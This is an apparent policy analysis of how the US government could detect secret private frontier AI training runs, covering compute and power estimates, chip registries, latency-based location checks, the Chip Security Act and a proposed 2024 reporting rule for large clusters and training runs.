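# Monitoring US Computing Infrastructure to Detect Unauthorized Frontier AI Training

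## What would the government be looking for, and how large is it?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In the United States, private companies develop them, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (the AI division of SpaceX, formerly xAI). The data centers they use each hold up to several hundred thousand specialized chips, and some recent ones hold more. A training run produces a model by repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to improve its output. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. Training and inference use the same chips, often in the same buildings.

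The US government has no monopoly on training frontier AI models. If only a state program could lawfully train them, the government would need a way to find a company that secretly trained one in the United States.

### The monopoly and its advocates

The federal government took more control over AI during 2026, but by other means. In July the Trump administration was choosing which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, though Anthropic and OpenAI still built the models. In June Trump had warmed to partial public ownership, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill that would give the government half ownership of the AI companies. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, warned that nationalization would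 speed up a fusion of corporations and government that had already begun, Fortune (2026) reported. The boldest proposal came in August, when the security writer Bruce Schneier and the researcher Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, called for turning the two companies into public agencies. Their research would be modeled on the national laboratories, and their computing would be run like a water or power utility.

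A government that owned all of OpenAI would still have competitors unless it also banned them from training models. Neither the US nor China has gone as far as total state control, though The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* finds that oversight is growing in both countries.

The exclusive version comes mostly from writers who worry about catastrophic risk, many of whom envision an international body. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a treaty organization that alone could train models above a set amount of computation. They reason that a model may become dangerous during training, before anyone can check the finished product, so prevention requires one tightly controlled facility and a ban on everyone else. National authorities would monitor and audit runs above a lower limit, and runs above a higher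 limit would be illegal by default. *Taking control* (2023) restates the plan and also makes the consortium responsible for preventing others from developing advanced AI illegally.

Two papers describe American variants. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a scenario in which the US government brings the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) into a single project under its direct control. The government might do so using the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive direct private industry. If such a project pooled the country's chips, it could effectively ban outside frontier runs without a law against them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) favors a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies that would consolidate frontier runs at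 one site, arguing that misuse is less likely when several decision-makers watch one place.

The research organization Forethought has published arguments for and against giving a single project a monopoly on developing AGI. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues for at least a short-term monopoly, because a developer without rivals can slow down, even for a few months at a time, just when AI begins to accelerate its own development, and because one developer's model is easier to protect from theft. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues, very tentatively, against centralizing. Western companies would race each other less, but China might speed up in response and try harder to steal the result. A single project would also be close to the government and have no outside rivals with the expertise to expose its misconduct, and the paper judges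 centralizing "probably net bad" because of this concentration of power.

Both positions assume that the monopoly holds. If a private company is secretly training the same model, a pause gains little, and the public bears the concentration of power without getting the pause. The government would therefore need to detect unauthorized training. How hard that would be depends on what the monopoly leaves in private hands. There would be little to monitor if the government requisitioned the chips, but a great deal if it reserved only training for itself and let companies keep their inference business. Inference took roughly half of OpenAI's computing capacity in 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the industry's computing. The company could have used any of those chips for training instead.

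### Training is common, unauthorized training would be rare

The size of a training run is the number of FLOPs (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers) it performs. Frontier runs take more than 10^26 FLOPs. No single chip could do that in a useful time, so developers use a cluster, which is a set of chips connected by a network fast enough for them all to work on one run.

An instrument that could tell training from inference without error would still not be enough to identify an unauthorized run, because companies under a monopoly would presumably still train small models and specialized scientific ones, and adapt old models to new customers. Epoch AI estimates that even at OpenAI, a frontier lab, most of the spending on research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training of models.

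To call a run unauthorized, an inspector has to know how many FLOP it will total and whether anyone permitted it. The total builds up over months and perhaps across several buildings. A cluster in the second week of a run looks much the same whether the run will last three weeks or thirteen. Permission is recorded in documents, so an inspector can't establish it by measuring the chips.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) similarly separate the task of finding chips from that of showing that known chips are not carrying out a large run. They write about treaties between states but expect many of the same mechanisms to work for domestic rules. For the second task, they describe "compute accounting", in which a data center records what its chips did, lets a verifier check the record, and then shows that the unexplained chip-hours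 are too few to add up to a violation.

Any detection method has a detection rate, which is the share of unauthorized runs it flags, and a false-alarm rate, which is the share of innocent cases it flags. When violations are rare, the false-alarm rate can matter more. For example, if one of 100 sites is guilty, a hypothetical test with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate will probably flag the guilty site and about five innocent ones. An inspector who acts on a flag will therefore be wrong roughly five times out of six. Repeating the test every month would produce about 60 false alarms a year.

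### From operations to chips to megawatts

The number of chips that a run needs follows from one formula:

chips = total FLOP / (peak speed × utilization × seconds)

The usual yardstick for peak speed is Nvidia's H100 chip. Its specification is 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, the figure in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, and about half of that, or 10^15, on the more precise 16-bit numbers that developers have traditionally used for training. Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that chips reach in practice, since they spend part of their time waiting for data from one another; 40% is a reasonable assumption. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds. A run of 10^26 FLOP, a round number that some American reporting rules have also used as a threshold, then requires

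10^26 / (10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 32,000 chips.

Epoch AI calculated the power consumption of H100s in its study of Grok 4, a model xAI released in July 2025. Each chip draws at most 700 watts. Switches, processors and other equipment around it roughly double that to 1.4 kilowatts, and cooling and power conversion add a fifth, bringing the peak to 1.7 kilowatts per chip. Average draw during training is about three quarters of the peak, or 1.3 kilowatts. The 32,000 chips therefore need about 45 megawatts (MW) at peak for the computing equipment and 55 MW for the whole site, which would average a little over 40 MW during training.

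| Size of run (FLOP) | Length | H100s at 40% utilization | Computing equipment | Whole site at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 90 days | 320 | 0.45 MW | 0.55 MW |
| 10^26 | 90 days | 32,000 | 45 MW | 55 MW |
| 10^26 | 180 days | 16,000 | 23 MW | 27 MW |
| 10^26 | 365 days | 7,900 | 11 MW | 13 MW |
| 5 × 10^26 | 90 days | 161,000 | 225 MW | 273 MW |
| 10^27 | 90 days | 322,000 | 450 MW | 547 MW |

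The top row shows 10^24 FLOP because Hausenloy and colleagues suggested that limit in 2023. Enforcing it today would mean searching for a few hundred chips that together draw about as much electricity as 450 homes. The difficulty of the search therefore depends heavily on where the legal limit is set.

All of these figures are uncertain, mostly in ways that would help a company hide. A developer willing to train for a year needs about a quarter of the chips that a 90-day run takes, although the model will be more outdated by the time it is finished. Training on 8-bit numbers could at best halve the count again. Utilization may also be higher than 40%. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training took 246 million H100-hours and about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which implies about 56% of the H100's 16-bit peak. Either estimate could be off, since both rest largely on vague public statements by xAI. At 56%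 utilization, the 90-day, 10^26 FLOP run needs only 23,000 chips.

Newer chips also do more work per watt. To compare sites with different hardware, analysts convert their capacity into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak performance. Among the largest sites in Epoch AI's data, those with recent Nvidia chips use roughly 0.8 kW for computing equipment per H100-equivalent, compared with 1.4 kW for the H100 itself. On such hardware, the 10^26 run would need about 26 MW instead of 45 MW, and the 10^27 run about 260 MW instead of 450 MW.

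The largest AI companies can afford training runs of 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train, assuming a rental price of around $2 per H100-hour. At that price, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million and a run of 10^27 FLOP about $1.4 billion.

### How large are frontier runs now?

An unauthorized run matters only if it could rival the state program, so the size to look for increases as frontier runs grow. By Epoch AI's count, xAI's Grok 3 became the first model above 10^26 FLOP in February 2025. Epoch AI projects about 30 models above that threshold by the start of 2027, so a run of that size is no longer exceptional. In September 2026, it still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run and estimated that training compute for frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

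The largest known training run may not be the largest one, because the developers of several models publish too little for Epoch AI to estimate the training compute directly. If the fivefold trend had continued from Grok 4, the largest run at the end of 2026 would be near 5 × 10^27 FLOP, equivalent to 1.6 million H100s running for 90 days. The trend is not smooth, however. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used less compute for the final training of GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although the total including experiments probably rose.

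Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they let a developer reach a given level of ability with fewer operations. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that this could eventually make a compute limit unworkable, and they propose lowering the limit over time. If a government lowered its limit from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, it would be looking for 3,200 chips drawing 4.5 MW. It seems safest to treat 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP as test cases, the first fairly easy to hide and the second harder, without assuming that either marks the point where a private model would begin to compete with the state's.

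### Three places to hide a run

A company could put those chips in three kinds of places, which need separate names because the evidence available to the government differs greatly among them.

In **Case A, a secret new site**, the company builds or converts a facility that the government does not know about. Epoch AI measures sites from satellite images and permits. In late November 2026 it covered 96 AI data centers worldwide, with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment. They range from under 50 MW to over 1,000 MW. A secret site for a 10^26 run would need 45 MW, making it one of the smallest on that list. A site for a 10^27 run on H100s would need 450 MW, slightly less than the fifth largest, a 473 MW campus in Malaysia.

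**Case B: capacity diverted inside a known site that the developer owns.** The site has a lawful purpose, but the company uses part of it for a forbidden run. The largest site by computing capacity in the same data is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1.11 million H100-equivalents and 946 MW of computing equipment. Over 90 days, a run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy 3% of its capacity, and a run of 10^27 FLOP about 29%. If all of its chips could work together at 40% utilization, they would finish the smaller run in under three days and the larger one in 26.

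A training run of 10^26 FLOP uses about 69 million H100-hours, or 0.7% of what Colossus 2 can supply in a year. To rule out such a run at a site that size, the government would have to account for more than 99% of the chips' time over the year. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so the share used by a run of fixed size has halved just as often. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected that by the end of 2027 one Microsoft campus in Wisconsin would be able to do more than 225 runs the size of GPT-4's every month.

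**Case C: capacity rented from compute providers.** The developer owns no site and rents chips from companies such as Amazon, Microsoft or CoreWeave, under its own name or someone else's. There is plenty to rent, since Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. A renter might also split the run across sites. Scher and Thiergart expect that a ban on large runs would push violators toward training spread over many modest sites, and they suggest that sites with, for example, 5,000 chips might then need monitoring. Seven sites of that size could together handle the 10^26 run, though less efficiently than a single site.

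The case a developer falls under depends on who owns its hardware. The table gives Epoch AI's median estimates, with 90% ranges, of the capacity each developer used in December 2025. It also gives the share of that capacity that a 90-day run of 10^27 FLOP would have taken.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | Share for a 10^27 run | Owner of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | 18% | Mostly cloud companies |
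| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | 20% | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | 27% | Mostly cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | 32% | Its parent, Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | 52% | SpaceXAI |

Every developer in the table could therefore have fitted such a run into its existing capacity, and for Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, no outside provider would have been able to notice. Hausenloy and colleagues thought that domestic enforcement would need no new monitoring because cloud providers already track the size of the runs on their machines. Their argument may hold for OpenAI and Anthropic, but it does not apply to a company that is its own provider.

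The distinction between owning and renting is also less clear than in the table. Amazon owns the campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, the largest in the world by power, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its only user, so a single tenant has more than 800,000 H100-equivalents to itself. At Colossus 2, the same source lists SpaceXAI alongside two customers, Anthropic and the software company Cursor, so cases B and C occur at the same site. Outsiders often cannot be sure who is using the chips in a finished building, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

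Developers can also change category. Anthropic's finances look like those of a company that rents its data centers. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). But the same IPO filing sets out plans for Anthropic's own data centers (Forlini, October 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Any frontier run inside those would belong to case B.

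## Could tracking AI chips show who holds enough of them?

A secret training run needs thousands of AI chips, wherever it takes place. If the government knew the owner and address of every AI chip in the country, it could list the companies able to complete a run of 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP. No US law requires such a list. The closest bill in Congress would check on chips sent abroad.

### Why chips can be counted

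Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset, but AI chips come from very few factories. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, made over 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warns that this concentration may not last, and that some hardware controls that depend on it need years of development. A government could start a chip registry sooner than those controls because a registry is mostly paperwork.

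The chips are also valuable enough for their owners to keep track of them. At the rental price of about $2 an hour used above, one H100 brings in up to $17,500 a year. Sellers keep records too. According to The Information, Nvidia now asks the smaller cloud companies known as neoclouds for customer lists before it allocates them any chips (cited in Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*).

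However, a seller's records can name the wrong buyer. CSIS also notes an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei obtained more than two million chips from the chip manufacturer TSMC through front companies. If that is right, TSMC knew how many chips it shipped but was wrong about who was getting them.

### The life of a chip in a registry

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recounts that the researchers Yonadav Shavit and Mauricio Baker each suggested a central chip registry in 2023. Each chip's entry might list its serial number, the company that bought it and where it runs. IAPS compares this kind of remote check to one for mobile phones, in which each phone has a unique number and networks refuse phones reported stolen.

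No government has built such a registry for AI chips inside the United States, so the steps below sketch how one could work.

1. **Manufacture.** The factory reports how many chips of each model it made and for whom. The designer gives each chip a serial number, ideally tied to a secret key inside the chip that lets it prove its identity.
2. **First sale.** The seller reports the buyer, and the buyer reports the address where the chips will run. Server makers and distributors often stand between the two, so they have to report as well.
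3. **Relocation.** The owner gives notice before moving chips to another site.
4. **Resale.** Both parties report the sale. If only one does, the mismatch is a reason to ask questions.
5. **Retirement.** The owner reports that a chip has failed or gone for scrap, and the manufacturer or recycler that received it confirms the serial number. Without that confirmation, the government has only the owner's word that the chip no longer works.
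6. **Audit.** Inspectors pick registered chips at random and ask to see them.

The audit can use a small sample. Suppose a company has registered a million chips but moved 32,000 of them, enough for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP, to a secret site. The missing share *f* is 3.2%, and the chance that a random sample of *n* chips includes at least one missing chip is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. For a sample of 93 chips, that chance is 95%.

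| Chips on the register | Share missing if 32,000 are elsewhere | Sample for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 80% | 2 |
| 100,000 | 32% | 8 |
| 1 million | 3.2% | 93 |
| 10 million | 0.32% | 935 |

Sampling each company separately is therefore more efficient than treating the whole country as one pool. Honest mistakes make the guilty company harder to identify. If 1% of all entries are wrong for innocent reasons, auditing 93 chips at each of 100 innocent companies will turn up about 93 discrepancies, while the guilty company's sample will contain only about three hidden chips. Inspectors could then take a second sample of 1,000 chips at each company where they found a discrepancy. About ten chips would be missing at an honest company, compared with about 42 at the guilty one.

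All of this assumes that the inspectors arrive at short notice and that the chips were registered. Sampling the register can't find unregistered chips.

### How small must the error be?

To look for unregistered chips, the government would have to compare the number that entered the country with the number it can account for. Nuclear inspectors do something similar with uranium and plutonium.

The size of the US stock is uncertain. By Epoch AI's median estimates, the five best-equipped developers used capacity equal to about 6.1 million H100s in December 2025, which was probably less than half of the world's total. Some of that capacity was abroad, and the stock has grown since. The table is based on an assumed US stock of 10 million H100-equivalents, with 20 million for comparison.

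| Run | H100-equivalents | Share of 10 million | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP in 90 days | 32,000 | 0.32% | 0.16% |
| 10^26 FLOP in 365 days | 7,900 | 0.08% | 0.04% |
| 10^27 FLOP in 90 days | 322,000 | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 10^27 FLOP in 365 days | 79,000 | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The registry would have to account for all but about 0.3% of the smaller stock to rule out a hidden 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP. It could miss 3% and still rule out a run of 10^27 FLOP, unless the developer used fewer chips and took a year.

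In a hypothetical case, sellers have delivered 10 million chips to US buyers. Inspectors or automatic checks have confirmed that 9.6 million are in place, and owners have documented 150,000 as exported and 200,000 as retired. The remaining 50,000 chips, or 0.5%, are unaccounted for. That is more than enough for the 10^26 FLOP run but far too few for a 90-day run of 10^27 FLOP. The export and retirement records are not fully reliable either. If they were false for a tenth of those chips, another 35,000 would be missing.

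The national total of unaccounted-for chips matters less than how they are spread across companies. If 500 companies have each lost track of 100 chips, the most likely explanation is poor bookkeeping, but if one company has lost track of 50,000, inspectors should visit it. The registry also has to record each chip's model, because newer chips are faster. Nvidia's B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100, so roughly 14,000 B200s could replace the 32,000 H100s.

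Estimates from public information are far less precise than this. Epoch AI's 90% range for OpenAI's capacity alone spans enough capacity for 29 of the smaller runs. Only a count by serial number could come close to 0.3% precision, and it seems doubtful that even this would do so in its first years.

### Checking a chip's location from a distance

Inspecting chips in person is slow, so it would help if chips could report their own locations. GPS is poorly suited to this because reception is poor in data centers and the signals can be faked. IAPS cites a demonstration in which researchers faked them for about $200. Most proposals instead estimate location from how long a chip takes to respond to a message.

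The method rests on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. In glass fiber, light covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs its reply with its secret key. Half the round-trip time gives an upper limit on the distance:

maximum distance in km = 200 × one-way delay in milliseconds

If a landmark receives the chip's reply after two milliseconds, the one-way delay is one millisecond and the chip is at most 200 km away. Each reply limits the chip's location to a circle around that landmark, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

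A slow answer proves much less, because internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues. In an IAPS example, a round trip from Seoul takes about 356 milliseconds to Shanghai and about 349 to Bratislava, although Bratislava is some nine times farther away. Radio signals can travel faster than light in fiber, so a cautious inspector would calculate distances using the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 km per millisecond, which no signal can exceed. The trade-off is that many chips that are where their owners say they are would then answer too slowly to confirm it. From trials with real network timings, IAPS expects this to happen often, perhaps in more than half of cases. These would all be false alarms if the government treated every unconfirmed chip as suspicious.

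Estimates of how accurately chips can be located vary. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill of that name, gives a median error of about 60 miles. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the error at 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). IAPS cites recent algorithms with a median error below 10 km (6 miles) where landmarks are dense.

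Any of these is good enough to tell most countries apart, which is what export control requires. An engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a chip that can establish it is in North America rather than northeast Asia. Enforcing a domestic monopoly requires much finer detail. The check could show that a chip registered in Ohio had moved to Texas, but not that it had moved to an unregistered warehouse across town. IAPS says that finding large clusters this way becomes impractical if the error exceeds several kilometers.

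Even a chip's exact location would not show the government who was using it, what it was computing or whether anyone had permitted the work. Location checks also don't work on chips with no internet connection. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which also supports the bill, describes location checks as a way for companies to prove where their chips are and accepts on-site audits as the alternative for offline data centers.

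### How hard is it to fool the check?

IAPS sorts potential violators by how much they would spend and how much they fear discovery. It places US technology companies in the lowest-threat group, for which it considers basic security enough. That seems right for a company that might skip some paperwork. But a company secretly training a frontier model has already decided to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on breaking the law undetected, so it belongs in the next group up, for which IAPS calls for exceptionally secure hardware or software.

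The published evidence suggests that such a company would have a fair chance of faking its chips' location. In one study that IAPS cites, attackers shifted a device's apparent location by up to 1,000 km and escaped detection 74% of the time, and they succeeded more often over shorter distances. In another, attackers who controlled a third of the landmarks moved the estimated location by about 700 km. Leasing a private fiber line, which can also distort the timing, costs roughly $100 to $1,500 per mile per month, which is trivial compared with the cost of even the smaller run. IAPS points out that a registry makes deception harder because the false location then has to match a specific address on file.

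The secret key is another weak point. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* says an owner with physical access might be able to extract it, and proposes identifying each chip by tiny differences in its hardware instead. The prototype recognized chips it had already measured with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

Cost is a weaker objection, because both available estimates are small compared with the value of the chips. IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a higher IAPS estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 landmark servers, or about $25,000 per server.

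Nvidia already has software of this kind. PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech*, citing Reuters, reports that the company had built an optional service that estimates a chip's location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers. Nvidia's free monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, now covers more than 100,000 chips, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. For comparison, Colossus 2 alone has the capacity of more than a million H100s. Martin also reports that on November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would make the tool compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States. The requirement does not apply to American neoclouds. Voltgrid News adds that the signed reports on which the tool relies work only on Nvidia's two latest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, which excludes the H100.

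### Congress is writing rules for exported chips

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop chip smuggling to China. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips and let it choose among several kinds. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists these as facility inspections, company attestations and location signals from the chips. Exporters would also have to tell the department when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was still where it should be.

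Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, not random ones, and that an owner who knows the date can move chips beforehand. The sampling calculation above would then be of little use.

For a domestic monopoly, the bill's scope is a bigger problem than its inspections. The bill covers chips exported to a foreign country, or transferred within or between foreign countries, so it doesn't cover a chip that goes from an American seller to an American data center. It might still help indirectly. One clause would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to record the location and end user of every exported chip, which would be close to a registry. With that record, the government could check how many of the chips missing from its domestic accounts had gone abroad. And if Nvidia had to build location checks into the chips it exports, it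 could presumably include them easily in the same models sold in the US.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded to the idea with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing, as Newsroom America reports. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Foster's account alone is not conclusive, because he has an interest in the bill. But James Petrie, a former firmware engineer at Intel, also expects the work to be modest, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, and Nvidia made its own announcement about Fleet Intelligence less than three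 weeks after Foster spoke.

The bill is now close to becoming law. On December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported the next day that congressional leaders were expected to release the text within days. It describes the measure as location tracking or inventory monitoring for chips shipped abroad, so the bill's scope appears not to have changed. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced chip. That bill would come much closer to what a monopoly needs if it applied inside the United States.

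### What smuggling says about hiding chips at home

Smuggling is the best available evidence of how large numbers of chips go missing. A Financial Times investigation found that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion reached China in three months, Transformer reports. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 33,000 chips, roughly enough for a 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, told Transformer that shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. Typically, a shell company in a third country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them, sends them on and then disappears.

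Nvidia did not have a clear view of whether its chips were being diverted, or at least did not admit to one. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any diversion. On December 3, 2026, he told senators he believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), adds that no company can stop smuggling alone.

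These figures don't measure the rate of diversion inside the United States. Smuggled chips end up where American inspectors can't follow, while a domestic company has offices to search and executives to prosecute. But a company that moves chips from Virginia to Nevada doesn't have to get them past customs, and it can buy them lawfully in its own name and start hiding them only later. In both cases, sales records alone, without later checks on the chips themselves, can miss enough chips for a frontier run.

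### Chips that a registry would miss, and owners it would not

Millions of chips were in use before any registry could begin. The government could order their owners to declare them and check the declarations against sellers' invoices, but records would be poorest for chips that had already been resold. This gap would shrink over time if the government monitored only training runs near the frontier, since those runs use more and more compute. It would shrink much more slowly under a fixed limit of 10^26 FLOP, because a stock of old H100s large enough to reach that limit will remain large enough for as long as the chips work.

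Some chips are never sold. Google designs its own, called TPUs, and Amazon designs a line called Trainium. When the same company designs, owns and uses a chip, the registry would have no buyer's report to compare with the seller's. It would need production figures from the factory, which is a good reason to start the count there. It would also need a reliable figure for each chip's speed, which might have to come from the company itself if nobody else uses the chip.

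Resale is easier to manage. AI chips usually come in servers of eight, so a buyer who wanted 32,000 secondhand chips would need 4,000 servers. If the registry exempted sales of fewer than 100 chips, the buyer would have to make more than 320 purchases to stay exempt, and any of the sellers might tell someone. With a limit of 10^24 FLOP, though, the buyer would need only 40 servers, so the registry would have to drop the exemption.

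A good registry would let inspectors rule out most US companies. A company with 2,000 H100s and no way to rent more would need almost four years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so inspectors could safely ignore it. That would leave the large developers, the cloud companies and perhaps some of their biggest customers, all of which have lawful reasons to own their chips. OpenAI and Anthropic would hardly appear as owners, because they mostly rent. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI would appear with far more chips than a run of 10^27 FLOP needs. All of those chips would be at their registered addresses whether or not the companies were using them to train a forbidden model.

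## Would a mandatory register of data centers list the sites that matter?

A data-center register would list buildings instead of chips, along with each building's owner and capacity, and owners would have to report this information. The United States has no such register for AI. It came closest between October 2023 and January 2025, when an executive order directed the Commerce Department to require companies to report large training runs and the clusters capable of them.

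### The 2023 order and the rule that never took effect

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, required reports from two groups. Companies developing "dual-use foundation models" (roughly, broad models that could seriously endanger security or public safety) had to describe their current and planned training, who held the finished model's parameters, how those parameters were protected, and the results of safety tests. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

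Commerce collected this information at least once. On January 26, 2024, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. The government can send such a survey only to companies it already knows about.

The next step would have made companies come forward themselves. In September 2024 BIS published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) that applied to any US company, organization or resident. Each quarter, they would have to notify BIS if they had done either of two things, or planned to within six months:

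- conducted a training run of more than 10^26 operations;
- acquired, developed or come into possession of a cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second and links faster than 300 gigabits per second (Gbit/s).

BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. After one notification, a company would have to keep filing until it had affirmed for seven quarters in a row that it had nothing to report. A company that had never filed wouldn't have to affirm anything, so BIS couldn't tell from its silence whether it had no large cluster or was hiding one.

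BIS expected the thresholds to cover between zero and 15 companies, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It estimated the paperwork at 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours per company if there were 15, which is enough for a fairly detailed report. BIS presented the rule as a study of what American industry could supply for national defense, not as a way to police a monopoly, and companies would not have needed permission for a training run. However, the law firm Mayer Brown, in *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024), expected the reports to inform later regulation, possibly including licensing.

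The rule was still a proposal in mid-November 2024, according to the policy database AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, ending its reporting requirements before BIS had issued a final rule.

### How much training fits under the thresholds?

At the H100's 16-bit speed, the cluster threshold works out as

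10^20 / 10^15 = 100,000 H100s.

At 40% utilization, such a cluster would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in

10^26 / (10^20 × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

The owner of 99,000 H100s would therefore have no cluster to report, but could train a reportable model in a month. In a year, the same chips could perform more than 10^27 FLOP. This is why the rule had to cover training runs as well as clusters.

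The thresholds were also ambiguous, because BIS counted "integer or floating-point operations" without specifying their numerical precision. A company that counted the H100's faster 8-bit operations would reach the cluster threshold with about 50,000 chips. BIS did resolve a similar ambiguity by specifying that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. Without that rule, one company could have reported twice as many operations as another for an identical run.

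Training included both initial training and later fine-tuning, but the rule gave no method for adding them together. A developer might have argued that two stages of 6 × 10^25 operations were separate runs, each below the threshold. Mayer Brown points out that the rule would have raised the network speed threshold from the order's 100 Gbit/s to 300 Gbit/s, which would have exempted some slower clusters.

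Quarterly reports would also have been too slow for an agency trying to stop a run, which would need notice within days, though they would be fast enough for studying an industry. Suppose a company had filed its report on April 15, decided the next day to start a run on 100,000 H100s, and finished it on May 15. Its next notification would be due on July 15. If BIS sent its questions that same day, the answers would be due on August 14, three months after the model was finished. Colossus 2 would finish the same run much sooner, so the delay would be longer.

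### Nobody would report a forbidden run

Commerce was asking companies to report lawful activity, so the main burden of reporting honestly was the paperwork. Under a monopoly, a company that reported a private run of more than 10^26 FLOP would be admitting a violation. Companies that obeyed the law would have no such runs to report, and a company that broke it would hide its run. The duty to report runs, which had made up for the high cluster threshold, would then do little except add a further charge against a company that got caught.

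The duty to report clusters could still work, because owning chips would presumably remain lawful. But the threshold would have to be much lower. It follows from the size of the forbidden run and the longest time a developer might spend on it:

cluster threshold = FLOP limit / (utilization × seconds)

For a limit of 10^26 FLOP and a run of up to a year, the threshold would be 10^26 / (0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7), or about 8 × 10^18 operations per second. That is 7,900 H100s, about a thirteenth of the threshold that Commerce proposed. Many more than 15 companies would probably have to file.

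### The registers that exist or are on their way

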